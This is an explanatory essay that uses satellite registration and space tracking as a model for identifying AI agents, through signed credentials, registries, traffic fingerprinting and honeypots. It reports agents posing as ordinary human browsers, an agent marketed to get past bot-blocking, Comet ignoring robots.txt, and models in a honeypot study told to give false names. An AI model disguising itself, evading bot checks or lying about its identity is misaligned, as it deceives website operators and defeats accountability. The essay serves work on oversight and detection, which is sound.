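| Type of agent | Safety fields | Empty | Share empty |
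| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat applications | 96 | 42 | 44% |
| Browser and computer agents | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Business platforms | 104 | 69 | 66% |

Claude Code, from Anthropic, was the only agent with information in all 8 safety fields, while the products of Moonshot AI and Manus had it in just 1. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Only 4 had a system card about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. A company with an empty field may still have done testing and kept the results private.

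The figures on identification matter more for a register. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice for 21 agents of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Only 7 agents had published, stable technical details that a website could use to recognise their visits. Another 6 appeared to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, which made them look like human visitors. The company behind one agent, Browser Use, advertises that the agent can get past bot-blocking systems and browse "like a human".

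Some of these companies have argued openly that their agents don't need to follow the rules for bots. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, says that an AI assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant". It uses this to justify ignoring robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that bots should not visit. Amazon has threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

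A company doesn't imitate a Chrome browser by accident, and this looks more deliberate than forgetting to register a month of launches. But no register required these companies to identify their agents, so they weren't quite evading one. Perplexity's position is like that of a state that considers a subsatellite outside the register's scope. If a law settled the question, some of these companies would probably comply, since they are well known and have a lot to lose.

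The Index also can't provide a registration rate. One website that Staufer and colleagues consulted lists more than 600 AI agents, but these are products rather than deployed agents. One product may have millions of users, and each business on a platform may build dozens of its own agents. The 30 agents in the Index come mostly from prominent companies, so the average developer probably discloses less.

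### Whether agents' operators would forget or hide

Some of the reasons satellites go unregistered would apply more strongly to agents. A small firm may not know that it has to register its agents, or may assume that its software supplier has done so. If the rules covered private individuals, people simply not taking part could become the most common reason agents go unregistered.

Large deployers would make different mistakes. They could automate registration and might normally register almost all their agents, but a software fault could leave out a million in an afternoon. That would be like the American lapse in 2013. An investigator should count lapses as well as missing entries, because a million omissions with one cause need only one correction.

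The comparison with satellites fails when owners deliberately avoid registration. A state gains little by leaving a satellite off the register, because other countries can usually see the launch and the launching states are liable for damage whether or not the satellite is registered. The owner of an agent that cheats suppliers may gain a great deal by leaving it off, because the suppliers may never discover whom to sue. Hiding an agent is also much easier. Anyone can run an open-weight model under a false name, whereas only a government can keep a satellite out of the American catalogue.

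Satellite registration also involves far fewer people than agent registration would. UNOOSA could learn why satellites were missing from the register by talking to officials from 46 states, who have a reputation to protect because they will deal with UNOOSA again next year. No agency could interview millions of agent owners, and many of them would have no reputation with it to protect.

Agents, too, might go unregistered mostly through oversight and rarely through evasion, because honest users probably far outnumber dishonest ones and many of them would forget to register. But the few who hid their agents on purpose would include many of the people a register most needs to identify. The 20 satellites deliberately left unregistered caused no comparable problem, because operators of secret satellites aren't normally trying to defraud anyone.

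High compliance among honest users would still help the wholesaler in Rotterdam, because it would make a missing entry more informative. Suppose that 1,000 agents order from the firm in a year, and that 10 of them work for cheats and are unregistered. If 90 per cent of the honest agents are registered, the other 99 are not. Only about 9 per cent of the unregistered agents would then be dishonest, and if the wholesaler refused them all, it would turn away about ten honest customers for each cheat.

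At 99 per cent compliance, only about 10 honest agents would lack an entry, and about half of all unregistered agents would be dishonest, so refusing an order from one would be much more reasonable. Cheats who registered under false names would still pass this test, so somebody would also have to verify the entries. To know whether compliance was 90 or 99 per cent, somebody would have to find and count the undeclared agents.

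## How objects are tracked without their operators' help

Space surveillance networks find undeclared satellites by recording whatever crosses a patch of sky and matching it against the objects already in their catalogues. Anything left unmatched may be new. This method shows only that an object is there and where it is going, and finding out whose it is can take months.

### From a short track to a catalogue entry

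A surveillance radar scans a fixed region of sky, which an object in low orbit crosses quickly. In *Application of Attributables to the Correlation of Surveillance Radar Measurements*, Reihs, Vananti and colleagues (2020) simulated a radar with a field of view 60 degrees wide and 20 degrees high, and found that objects most often stayed in view for about 50 seconds. Every few seconds, the radar measures the object's distance, its direction and how fast it is approaching or receding. The short series of measurements from one pass is called a *tracklet*.

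The network's software first compares the tracklet with the catalogue. It calculates where each known object should have been at that moment and looks for one close enough to the measurements. If it finds a match, it uses the new measurements to correct the object's recorded orbit, which improves the next prediction. A catalogued orbit therefore stays accurate only if sensors keep detecting the object.

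A tracklet that matches nothing in the catalogue is an *uncorrelated track*. A fifty-second tracklet covers about 1 per cent of a low orbit, which may be too little to work out the rest reliably. Reihs and colleagues therefore look for a second unmatched tracklet that could belong to the same object. They take a position from each and calculate the orbits that would connect the two positions in the time between them. There may be several, because the number of times the object went round in between is unknown. Each orbit implies a speed towards or away from the radar, so they choose the one that best fits the measured speeds. If the fit is good enough, the pair becomes a candidate for a new catalogue entry.

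Many of these candidates turn out to be satellites already in the catalogue. Porcelli (2022), who studied the problem at the engineering firm GMV, identifies manoeuvres by working satellites as the main source of apparent new objects. When a satellite fires its thruster, it leaves its predicted path and appears where no known object is expected. Unless someone links the new orbit to the old one, the satellite is catalogued twice.

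Trackers can lose track of a satellite for a while after a large manoeuvre. On 1 August 2026, McDowell wrote in his newsletter, Jonathan's Space Report (2026), that two Chinese relay satellites had probably reached geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite takes one day to circle the Earth. American trackers had not yet found either of them there.

### The matching test

"Close enough" has a precise meaning. Let z be the measured position and ẑ the position that the catalogue predicts. The software calculates

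d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ)

where S is a matrix describing the combined uncertainty of the measurement and the prediction. The quantity d, called the Mahalanobis distance, is the size of the miss relative to the expected error. When the errors in different directions are independent, the formula is simple: divide the miss in each direction by its standard deviation, square the results and add them up.

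Suppose the error in a satellite's predicted position has a standard deviation of 1 kilometre along its path and 0.2 kilometres across it. Predictions are usually worse along the path, because a small error in the estimated speed puts the satellite further ahead of or behind its predicted position with each orbit. A radar records one track near the predicted positions of two catalogued satellites.

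| Candidate | Miss along the path | Miss across the path | Calculation | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite A | 1.5 km | 0.1 km | (1.5 ÷ 1)² + (0.1 ÷ 0.2)² | 2.5 |
| Satellite B | 0.5 km | 0.3 km | (0.5 ÷ 1)² + (0.3 ÷ 0.2)² | 2.5 |

With two directions and normally distributed errors, d² for a correct match stays below 5.99 in 95 per cent of cases. Both satellites are within that limit. B's predicted position was only 0.58 kilometres from the measured one and A's was 1.5 kilometres away, but A's miss is mostly in the direction where large errors are common. The track fits the two equally well, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. A wrong choice would put the measurements into the wrong satellite's orbit calculation and spoil the next prediction.

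A later track normally shows which satellite is which. If satellite A takes one second longer than satellite B to orbit the Earth, it falls about 110 kilometres further behind B each day, and the two soon become easy to tell apart. This method works badly when satellites have almost the same orbit and stay close together.

A distance test can also reject correct matches. With a 95 per cent limit, it rejects one in twenty even when the satellite has not manoeuvred. *Improved Uncooperative Spacecraft Maneuver Detection with Space-based Optical Observations* (2025) describes a satellite that fired its engine for a long time. The test in that example compares positions in three dimensions and sets a limit of 3.38 on d itself, which should include about 99 per cent of correct matches. The usual calculation gave a distance of at least 4.99, so the software would have treated the satellite as a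 different object. A version designed for long manoeuvres brought the distance below the limit.

### What is too small to follow

The American public catalogue includes objects as small as about 10 centimetres. NASA's 2026 guide to tracking small satellites reports that the US squadron that maintains the catalogue is tracking more than 50,000 objects. A newer radar, the Space Fence in the Marshall Islands, can track some objects smaller than 10 centimetres.

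McDowell's total of 34,641 catalogued objects is much lower, probably in part because it leaves out objects that trackers can follow but have not identified. According to his newsletter, the US Space Force reserves the numbers 70000 to 99999 as temporary labels for such objects. The permanent numbers therefore jumped from 69999 to 100000, and some older software that expected five digits stopped working.

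The limit also depends on the type of sensor. *Space Surveillance with High-Frequency Radar* (Hennessy, Yardley and colleagues, 2025) describes an Australian military radar that uses radio waves about 10 metres long. It can watch a region 90 degrees wide at once, and for large satellites it performs as well as much bigger installations. But small objects reflect such long waves poorly, so it will not detect small debris or CubeSats (satellites built from 10-centimetre cubes).

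Most debris is too small for the catalogue. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) puts the number of millimetre-sized pieces at around 100 million, or about 2,000 for every trackable object. A piece that size can end a mission by puncturing a fuel tank or damaging a battery.

NASA samples this smaller debris with two radars. Below an altitude of 1,000 kilometres, one detects pieces as small as 5 to 7 millimetres and the other detects pieces as small as 2 to 3 millimetres. Each points in a fixed direction and counts whatever passes through its beam. The crossing is too short to give a precise orbit, so analysts assume each piece has a circular orbit and estimate its height and tilt. They can estimate how much debris there is at a given altitude, but not when a particular piece will pass through the beam again.

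Even this rough information can reveal events that nobody reported. In mid-2024 a new group of small objects appeared below 500 kilometres, in orbits tilted about 88 degrees to the equator, and remained there throughout 2025. NASA knows of no break-up that would explain them. Its analysts suspect that something is slowly shedding pieces, but have not identified it.

Telescopes also detect objects missing from the public catalogue. *Serendipitous Detection of Orbital Debris by the International Liquid Mirror Telescope* (2023) reports on 515 images taken over ten nights in 2022 with a telescope that can only point straight up. Of the 83 objects that crossed its view, 43 matched orbits on Space-Track and 40 did not. Some of the 40 may have been secret satellites or known objects with outdated orbits, and one small patch of sky is a poor basis for estimating a worldwide total. The results still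 show that astronomers can find many unmatched objects without looking for them.

### A hundred small satellites at once

Small satellites often share a rocket. SpaceX's Transporter-16 mission carried 119 payloads in March 2026, according to Payload (2026). Such missions release many similar satellites into nearly the same orbit within a short time, so one track may fit several of them, as in the example of A and B.

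The satellites drift apart slowly if they leave the rocket at similar speeds. In a low orbit, two satellites whose forward speeds differ by 1 centimetre per second separate by about 170 metres per orbit, or 2.6 kilometres a day. If their predicted positions are uncertain by a kilometre, trackers may need several days to be confident that they are following two objects and to know which track belongs to which satellite.

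They then have a hundred orbits and a hundred names, with nothing to show which name belongs to which orbit. Kelso (2017), in *Challenges Identifying Newly Launched Objects*, points out that military radar and telescope observations do not include a positive identification. Large operators often have their own tracking networks and can recognise their satellites by their signals, but many CubeSat teams have no independent way to track theirs.

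The main obstacle to matching unidentified objects with satellite names is that some satellites never provide the evidence to confirm a match. Skinner (2021), an expert on space traffic at The Aerospace Corporation, illustrates the difficulty by calculating that ten objects can be paired with ten names in 3,628,800 ways, and twenty with twenty in about 2.4 quintillion. The task is easier than these totals suggest because nobody has to test every complete arrangement. Twenty objects and twenty names form only 400 possible pairs, and each confirmed match removes one object and one name from the search.

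Observers can identify a transmitting satellite by its radio signal. The received frequency is higher as the satellite approaches and lower as it moves away, and the exact pattern depends on the orbit. An observer can calculate the pattern for each candidate object and see which one matches the signal. But a small team usually has an antenna with a narrow beam and a satellite with a weak transmitter, so it needs a fairly good estimate of the orbit before it can detect the signal.

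Skinner calls the result a paradox. A satellite may fail because its owner couldn't find it in time to fix a fault, and once it has failed it is harder to identify. Of the CubeSats launched outside commercial constellations between 2000 and the time of Skinner's paper, 27 per cent were dead on arrival or failed soon afterwards. On some shared launches, 10 to 20 per cent of the objects were still unidentified after six months or more.

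The team behind CuPID, a small science satellite, had six possible positions for it shortly after launch. *On-orbit No-contact Anomaly Debug Procedure for the CuPID Cubesat* (2023) explains that the launch provider's estimate arrived a day late and that nobody had yet claimed some of the other objects. As radar measurements improved and other institutions claimed their satellites, the team was able to identify CuPID's position after about a week, although it still did not respond to commands.

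Larger launches take longer to catalogue. After the SSO-A mission of December 2018, trackers needed 11 days to catalogue all 64 objects, according to Wallner and Minelli. Transporter-14 launched on 23 June 2025, and Jonathan's Space Report noted on 18 July that the Space Force had still released no orbits for it. The Space Force released them the next day, 26 days after launch. By 15 August, Jonathan's Space Report (2025) still could not match 22 of the 69 expected payloads to catalogued objects.

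At least one object from that launch was still unidentified more than a year later. The *Spacecraft information* page on the tracking website In-The-Sky, with orbital data from 6 August 2026, listed it as "TRANSPORTER-14 OBJECT AE" and left the owner blank. The page also listed it as an active satellite, although it is unclear how anyone could know that without knowing which satellite it was. An object from Transporter-16 had a similar placeholder name twelve weeks after launch.

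Some objects are tracked but never identified. A volunteer satellite database still listed one object from the Transporter-5 mission of May 2022 as an "Unknown Satellite" when it fell back into the atmosphere in November 2025 (eu1sat, 2025, *Suggested Edit for Satellite*), although its orbit had been in the public catalogue all along.

### Making satellites easier to identify

The cheapest remedies change how the rocket releases its satellites. Skinner suggests waiting one or two orbits between pairs, so that trackers can deal with each pair before the next appears. But releasing 100 satellites in pairs, one pair per orbit, would take more than three days.

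The direction of release also affects how easily trackers can tell satellites apart. A satellite pushed sideways, or straight up or down, comes back towards its starting point on every orbit and stays close to the others. One pushed forwards rises into a higher orbit, takes longer to go round and falls behind, while one pushed backwards drops lower and moves ahead. Releasing pairs forwards and backwards therefore spreads them out along the orbit, and the order of release helps trackers tell which is which. Skinner adds that operators, launch providers and trackers should agree on the planned order and exchange contact details months before launch.

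Operators can also attach a tag. NASA's guide describes several kinds.

| Tag | How it works | If the satellite is dead | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite-navigation beacon | Calculates its position and sends it by radio, for example through a commercial satellite network | Works if it has its own power | Takes the most space and power, and needs a radio licence |
| Optical licence plate | Flashes a coded pattern that a telescope can read | Versions flown so far used the satellite's power; a self-powered one is planned | Needs a clear night and a known orbit |
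| Radio tag | Answers a radio signal with a short burst of data | Works for about 30 days on its own battery | Needs a large antenna on the ground |
| Corner-cube reflectors | Send laser light back to the ground, where observers count the reflectors | Works without power | Needs a precise orbit, and only a few satellites can have different numbers of reflectors |
| Van Atta array | Sends radar energy back towards its source | Works without power | Satellites with identical arrays look the same |

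The best-known optical licence plate is ELROI, from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its designers want to make it as small as a Scrabble tile and power it with its own solar cell. In 2024 and 2025, larger versions definitively identified two CubeSats. ELROI's light is too faint to find by searching the whole sky, so it can only identify objects that somebody is already tracking.

A beacon is the most useful tag in the first few days because it transmits its own position and does not need a previously known orbit. A radio tag's battery could run out while the satellite's owner waits for public orbits. On Transporter-14, a tag with a 30-day battery would have had about four days left when those orbits became available.

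Faster tracking would help satellites that have no tag. In June 2025 the US government awarded companies $10.1 million to work on the period just after launch, when satellites' positions are uncertain, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *OSC Announces Awardees of the Commercial COLA Gap Pathfinder* (2025). LeoLabs, one of those companies, says it has catalogued dozens of satellites from shared launches within seven days, which would be a large improvement on 26 days. Trackers can determine orbits faster on their own, but a catalogued satellite may still lack a name, because naming a silent satellite with no tag depends on what its operator and the launch company can tell them.

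### Other people's catalogues

ESA combines data from American and Russian trackers, and the European Union also has its own Space Surveillance and Tracking programme. China is adding sensors in orbit. In July 2026, a commercial Chinese rocket launched Gande 1-01, a satellite for tracking debris.

Several companies keep private catalogues. ExoAnalytic and Slingshot Aerospace operate hundreds of telescopes between them, mainly to follow objects in higher orbits. LeoLabs uses radars in several countries to track objects in low orbits. The company says it tracks nearly 25,000 objects, including 99.3 per cent of those in the American public catalogue and 98.56 per cent of the catalogued debris.

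Amateurs also track satellites whose orbits the US government keeps secret. Orbital Focus uses their observations for these satellites and takes most of its other orbits from Space-Track. It lists two American reconnaissance satellites that launched with 21 Starlinks in January 2025. SpaceX had not declared that they were on the rocket, but both have catalogue numbers and known orbits.

On a forum run by the Libre Space Foundation, volunteers with radio receivers help small teams find their satellites. In *Transporter-14 Rideshare*, one volunteer showed that Space-Track had given the name TPA-1 to the wrong object, 64531. The satellite's signal did not fit that object's orbit but closely matched the orbit of object 64533, and Space-Track later changed the entry. After a big launch the next year, a team wrote in *Transporter-16 Rideshare* that it suspected object 88060 was its satellite, EMISAR,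 but could not confirm this because communication was unreliable. That number is in the range reserved for unidentified objects.

McDowell's catalogue combines official data with other evidence and marks some of its guesses. In *Transporter-16 Rideshare*, a volunteer explained that the catalogue's link between the satellite Vegafly-1 and object 68420 was only a placeholder. The catalogue has a code for such cases, and websites that reuse the data need to show that code, or their readers will mistake a random pairing for an identification.

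McDowell also compares catalogues with operators' statements. In February 2026, Jonathan's Space Report (2026) described two objects that American trackers had filed under a Russian Soyuz launch of 28 December. The company Fergani Space had said that its space tug, launched earlier on Transporter-15, moved to an orbit of 530 by 720 kilometres and released a CubeSat. The Space Force listed nothing from Transporter-15 in that orbit, but the two objects filed under the Soyuz launch fitted well. McDowell suspects that they are the tug and its CubeSat. The two launches had almost the same orbital plane, so they would have been easy to confuse.

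The same issue describes a catalogued object that may not exist. Early reports said that the first flight of China's Gushenxing-2 rocket had failed on 17 January. The next day American trackers catalogued an object in an orbit consistent with that launch. McDowell thinks the rocket probably did fail and the entry is an error, but he was waiting for more information.

These disagreements are mostly about names and origins, and much less about whether something is in a particular orbit. Radar measures position directly, but an object's launch, its owner and whether it still works have to be inferred from other evidence, so users should trust those parts of an entry less. Declarations are therefore still useful when tracking is good. The Fergani case, for example, came to light only when the operator said where its tug had gone.

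Agreement between catalogues can also be misleading. Unmanned Airspace's *Active satellite population "rises 29% in last year to nearly 17,000"* reports that the tracking company Look Up counted 16,819 active satellites in 2026, only nine more than McDowell did in September. If both counts rely on the same American data, the second does little to confirm the first. An observation from a separate sensor is better evidence. *Detecting space objects with Earth-observation radar satellites* (2026), for example, reports that about 21 minutes of data from such satellites contained echoes from 76 catalogued objects, including a piece of debris only 42 kilometres away.

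### Why tracking works at all

An object in orbit is difficult to hide because it reflects sunlight and radar whether or not its owner cooperates, and most orbits carry it over or within sight of other countries. Governments can keep an orbit out of the public catalogue, but they can't stop amateurs from observing the object. Small size hides an object better than secrecy does, because nobody can track an individual millimetre-sized fragment from one day to the next.

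Orbits are also predictable, forwards and backwards. Russia launched 16 communications satellites on 19 July 2026 without announcing the time. McDowell traced their orbits back from tracking data issued days later and estimated that the launch was at about 17:50 UTC. Another observer, Bob Christy, added sightings from Hawaii and got 17:51. Thrusters and air resistance make predictions less accurate, but a satellite has limited fuel and cannot jump to the other side of the Earth.

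Finally, a satellite cannot copy itself. It can break up, as China's Yaogan 50-02 did, leaving 42 catalogued pieces, but the pieces do not do its work. Every new satellite has to be launched on a rocket, so trackers know roughly when to expect new ones and how many.

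## Recognising an agent: signed credentials and outside observation

Few satellites carry a tag that outside observers can read from the ground. An AI agent can carry a credential that any website can check in a fraction of a second, but if it presents none, the website may have no way to recognise it when it returns.

### How a stranger checks a credential

The check relies on digital signatures, which use a pair of keys, very long numbers that a computer generates together. The owner publishes one key and keeps the other private. Software uses the private key and a message to calculate a code, the signature. Anyone who has the public key can confirm that the signature fits that exact message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. With a sound method, nobody can work out the private key from the public one in any practical amount of time.

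Suppose a firm in Antwerp has an agent that wants to buy lamps from the wholesaler in Rotterdam. The exchange could go like this:

1. The deployer confirms who its customer is and issues a credential for the agent. The credential identifies the firm and lists what the agent may do, such as ordering up to €10,000 of bicycle parts. It also contains an expiry time and the agent's public key. The deployer signs all of this with its own private key.
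2. The agent sends its order with the credential attached and signs the order with the agent's private key. The order includes a one-off number from the wholesaler's website, so nobody can record the message and send it again later.
3. The wholesaler's software checks the credential against the deployer's public key. If the signature fits, the deployer issued the credential and nobody has altered it.
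4. The software takes the agent's public key from the credential and checks the signature on the order. Somebody who had only copied the credential would fail here, because they wouldn't have the private key.
5. It compares the order with the permissions. An order for €9,000 passes, but one for €12,000 does not.
6. It checks that the credential has not expired and that the deployer has not revoked it.

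Revocation is the hard step, because the wholesaler needs up-to-date information from the issuer. Short expiry times help. If a credential lasts one hour, a thief who steals both it and the private key can misuse it for at most an hour, even if the wholesaler never hears about the theft.

### Three threats to an ID

Chan and colleagues describe three ways in which somebody could interfere with an agent ID, and suggest existing technology that could prevent each one.

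| Threat | What it would look like in Rotterdam | Defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tampering | Somebody alters a genuine ID on its way to the wholesaler, for example by raising the spending limit | An encrypted connection, such as most websites already use |
| ID spoofing | A cheat invents an ID and pretends that a well-known deployer issued it | The deployer's signature, with a trusted third party confirming whose public key it is |
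| Instance spoofing | A cheat attaches another agent's genuine ID to its own agent | A signature that binds the ID to the particular messages the agent sends |

One suggested answer to instance spoofing is C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements about origin to photographs and other content. In the Rotterdam exchange, the agent's signature on the order serves the same purpose. It works only if no other agent has the key, and keys can be copied. An agent that starts 17 copies of itself could give them all the same key, and the wholesaler would then know which group had placed the order but not which copy. The deployer could avoid this by holding the keys itself and assigning a separate one to each instance.

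An ID can pass every check and still be wrong, because a signature proves only who made a statement, not whether it is true. If the customer in Antwerp opened its account under a false name, the deployer would sign that name in good faith and all six steps would succeed. Chan and colleagues therefore treat trust in the issuer as a separate condition, and note that even a trustworthy issuer can make mistakes.

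A valid ID also doesn't prove that an AI agent is at the other end. As *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out, an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, just as a program can log in with a person's password. The wholesaler may not mind, since the same firm owes the money either way. It matters more to a hospital that has approved a particular AI system and needs to know that this system is giving the answers.

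Relying heavily on IDs could also hurt innocent people. Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker's agent might send spam or break into computers under somebody else's ID, and that the person blamed may not have the expertise to show what went wrong. They advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. A signed order is strong evidence that somebody used the Antwerp firm's key, and usually it was the firm that used it.

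### What is in use and what is only a proposal

Some agents already sign their requests to websites. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs each request, and the website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. At the end of 2025, it was the only one of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues that did this. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, has one programme for recognising registered bots and another for agents that sign their requests.

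These signatures use a method called Web Bot Auth. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the group standardising it adopted a draft of the protocol in September 2026. The method still has no agreed format for showing that a particular user authorised the agent. The wholesaler could therefore confirm that an order came from ChatGPT Agent and would know to contact OpenAI, but could not tell from the signature which of OpenAI's customers owed the €9,000.

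ERC-8004 is a set of public registries on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), one registry gives each agent a number, another collects feedback from the agent's clients, and a third records independent checks of its work. In principle, the wholesaler could use them to find out whether an agent had cheated a supplier in Lyon.

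In practice, most entries provide little information. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum's main network. Only 2,144 had a link to a description, and the researchers could retrieve structured details for just 72. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites two studies which found that many entries were placeholders and that few registered agents did much. ERC-8004 may contain thousands of entries for nonexistent agents, whereas the UN register's problem is missing satellites. Each ERC-8004 entry is also a transferable token, so a buyer could acquire a good reputation that somebody else had earned.

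Official standards are at an earlier stage. Kurtz and Krawiecka report in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) that a cybersecurity centre within NIST, the US standards agency, began a project in 2026 on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. They take this as a sign that American standards are on the way. They also describe A2A, a Google protocol in which each agent publishes a card listing what it can do and how to log in to it. Other agents use the card to decide whether to give that agent work. The protocol does not yet provide a verifiable record of who is accountable when one agent delegates to another.

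Experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety made "traceable identity" one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They want each agent to have a unique identifier that others can verify, with credentials that list what the agent may do, expire after a set time and cannot be transferred to another agent. Deployers would renew the credentials whenever the underlying model changed. Cloud companies would tie them to the computers where the agent is supposed to run, so a stolen credential wouldn't work elsewhere. The principle doesn't specify a protocol, so two companies could both follow it and still be unable to read each other's credentials.

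Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more specific plan from an August 2026 workshop. A user would register an agent with an independent registry and receive a *pairwise pseudonymous identifier*. Like a number plate, the identifier would mean little to a passer-by, but the registry could trace it to a legal person. A wholesaler dealing with the agent could ignore the identifier, confirm that it was valid, or ask for more information, such as the limits of the agent's authority. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive details and release them only through a legal process.

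In standard usage, "pairwise" means that each business receives a different identifier for the same agent. This stops businesses from using the identifier to track a person across websites, but it also means that the suppliers in Lyon and Rotterdam could not discover on their own that the same agent had cheated them both. Only the registry could make that connection, so the plan would need a rule for when it should do so.

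Two internet drafts define identity differently. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, and an individual's draft has no official standing. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) gives each agent an ID that is a hash of its founding document, which names an accountable owner. If the agent changes owner, it gets a new ID. Each time the agent acts, the software creates a signed record that includes a hash of the previous record. If someone removes a record from the middle of the sequence, the next record refers to a missing one, and auditors should treat the gap as evidence of forgery or omission.

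Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, ties an agent's identity to hardware. Many computers contain a security chip with a manufacturer-certified key that nobody can copy, so a person who wanted a thousand top-tier identities would need a thousand devices. Agents without such a chip could join at a lower level of trust. Drake compares the registry to "a birth certificate office, not a police department". Identities would be permanent and irrevocable, though a registrar could cut an identity's link to a lost or compromised device.

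Drake's system allows human operators but doesn't require them, so the wholesaler might trace an unpaid bill to a particular chip and find no person responsible for it. Hardware is also a poor way to identify agents that move between machines in a data centre. Hood's chain suits the wholesaler better because it ends at a named owner, although somebody still has to verify the name.

| Design | What the identifier leads to | Status |
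| --- | --- | --- |
| Web Bot Auth | The company that operates the agent | In use; a standards group has adopted a draft |
| ERC-8004 | An entry on a blockchain, which may have no description | In use, with many apparent placeholders |
| Pairwise pseudonymous identifiers | A legal person, through a registry | Workshop proposal |
| Hood's identifier chain | A named owner and a record of each action | Individual draft, with an expiry date of 3 December 2026 |
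| Drake's registry | A device, if the agent has suitable hardware | Individual draft, with an expiry date of 24 November 2026; Drake's company has an implementation |

None of this helps people who run agents on their own computers unless they can get a credential easily. Chan and colleagues suggest Let's Encrypt, a service that automated certificates for websites, as a model. A similar service could issue IDs through the software that runs the agent. Automation would make it easy to prove that an agent had a certain key, but proving that the user's name was real would be much harder.

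### Recognising agents by their traffic

A website receives information about its visitors even if they present no credential. It receives the network address, which may belong to a data centre or a home. The first message of an encrypted connection, which uses the TLS protocol, differs slightly between programs. The browser reports details such as screen size, and the page can record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Together these details form a *fingerprint*.

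In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested how much each kind of information helps. In January and February 2026, they sent six AI web agents, older automation tools and human visitors to a set of test websites. They trained software on 80 per cent of 1,370 recorded visits, then tested whether it could identify which tool had made each remaining visit, or whether a human had.

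| Information used | Correct identifications |
| --- | --- |
| Network address | 59.6% |
| TLS message | 45.4% |
| Network address and TLS message | 80.6% |
| Browser details | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

Agents that ran in the cloud were easiest to recognise. ChatGPT Agent's TLS message alone identified it every time. Agents on a user's own computer shared the user's network connection and often the same kind of browser, so the website needed the browser details to tell them apart. The human visits all came from the researchers' two computers, so the 99.3 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often the software would misclassify an ordinary customer as an agent.

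Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, used a larger group of people. They ran seven agents 1,000 times each on three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting on a forum. Then 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. Behaviour turned out to be very revealing. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, for instance, while people moved the mouse across the screen. Using behaviour alone, the software got an F1 score of 0.9994. (F1 combines how many of the identifications were correct with how many visits of each type the software found, and 1 is perfect.)

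The score fell sharply when the researchers trained the software on two of the tasks and tested it on the third.

| Task left out of training | F1, behaviour alone | F1, behaviour and browser details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

A real website would be in a similar position, because its pages would differ from those in the training data. It would also have to decide quickly. A classifier using behaviour alone took about three minutes to reach its best accuracy, and by then the agents had usually finished. Adding browser details cut this to about one minute. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. Its software identified six agents, human visitors and older web crawlers with 100 per cent accuracy from complete visits, but its F1 score was only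 a little over 0.6 after three requests.

Even a perfect test result leaves room for many errors. When Wang and colleagues combined behaviour and browser details on familiar tasks, the software made no mistakes, but the test included only about 109 human visits. A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, which is 2.8 per cent here. A shop with 10,000 human visitors a day might mistake up to about 275 of them for agents. The real uncertainty is greater because the visits came from students, who each contributed several and are not typical of all shoppers.

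All three studies also tested the software only on types of visitor in its training data. These programs would put an unfamiliar agent into whichever known group it most resembled, whereas radar operators can leave a track unmatched. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding new agents to the training data as they appear, which would require continual updates.

### Decoys and scans

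A *honeypot* is a decoy computer that looks useful to an attacker. Nobody has an honest reason to log in to one, so its owner worries less about accusing a customer by mistake. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built honeypots to identify the AI model behind an attack and its *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands.

One decoy appears to hold secret keys. To get them, the agent has to name its model and write short explanations of what it is doing. Models differ in word choice and in the details they include, so the system compares the writing with samples from known models and picks the closest. It identifies the harness from its behaviour, such as how long it waits before timing out a slow command.

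Pasquini and colleagues measure how revealing a question is by its *discriminative power*:

δ(g) = E[TV(g(A), g(A′))]

Here g is the question, A and A′ are two different attackers, and E is the average over all pairs of attackers. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in how often the two attackers give each answer. Suppose the decoy asks for a username. One attacker enters "admin" 70 per cent of the time and "root" 30 per cent, while the other enters them 60 and 40 per cent of the time. The distance is (0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.1, so the question does very little to distinguish them. If the two attackers never gave the same answer, the distance would be 1 and a single reply would be enough to tell them apart.

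The system named the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time and, in a separate experiment, the right harness out of four in 92 per cent of runs. The first figure depends partly on the agents' honesty, because the system uses the model's declared name if it looks valid and examines the writing only if the name looks invalid. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the declarations became unreliable but the writing was still informative.

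Knowing an agent's model and harness still leaves many suspects. Fifteen models and four harnesses make 60 combinations. If a million agents were spread evenly across them, each combination would include nearly 17,000. An investigator who identified the culprit's model and harness could use that to help warn other victims, but would not know whom to sue.

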